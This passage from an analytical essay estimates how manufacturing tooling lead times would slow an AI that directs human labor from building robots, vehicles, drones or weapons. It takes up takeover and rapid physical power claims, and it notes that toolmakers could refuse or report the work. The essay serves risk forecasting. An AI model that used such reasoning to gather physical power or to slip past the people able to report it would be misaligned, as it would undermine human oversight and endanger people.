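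A billion robots would take much more than that. On current trends, Denain and Rivière expect humanoid production to reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Growing from there to a billion in one year means doubling output about every four weeks, which is less time than it takes to make most steel molds. A planner could order all the tools at the start, but then tool shops would need the capacity to make them all at once. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million a year is plausible three years after a surge in demand. They assume human managers, so their estimate doesn't rule out a faster rise under superintelligent ones. But the commenter's figure is at least 100 times higher, and the commenter doesn't explain how anyone would make the tools.

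### What follows for claims of rapid physical power

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how long it would take to develop particular technologies. As an example, it quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a civilization of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating the time or resources it would need. Tooling lead times can supply part of that estimate for any product that people would make in ordinary factories. They don't help with estimates for nanotechnology, which might not need dies.

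By these estimates, an AI directing human workers could get through one or two generations of a large machine, such as a car-sized product with new body dies, in two years. It could perhaps get through four if AI shortened die design and tryout as much as the 27-week case assumes. Either way, there would be little room for trial and error. Someone who expects ten generations in that time needs to explain which steps would disappear. Until the tools are ready, the AI also depends on toolmakers and suppliers who could refuse the work or report it.

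Tooling would delay the production of small machines much less. A drone with a molded body and purchased motors needs tooling more like the toaster's than the car's, so an AI might have a new model in production one to five months after finishing the design, if it could get the electronics. It could revise that model several times a year, and existing factories could meanwhile make more of the weapons they already produce. A slow start in producing aircraft or vehicles would therefore be weak evidence that an AI directing human labor had gained little physical power.
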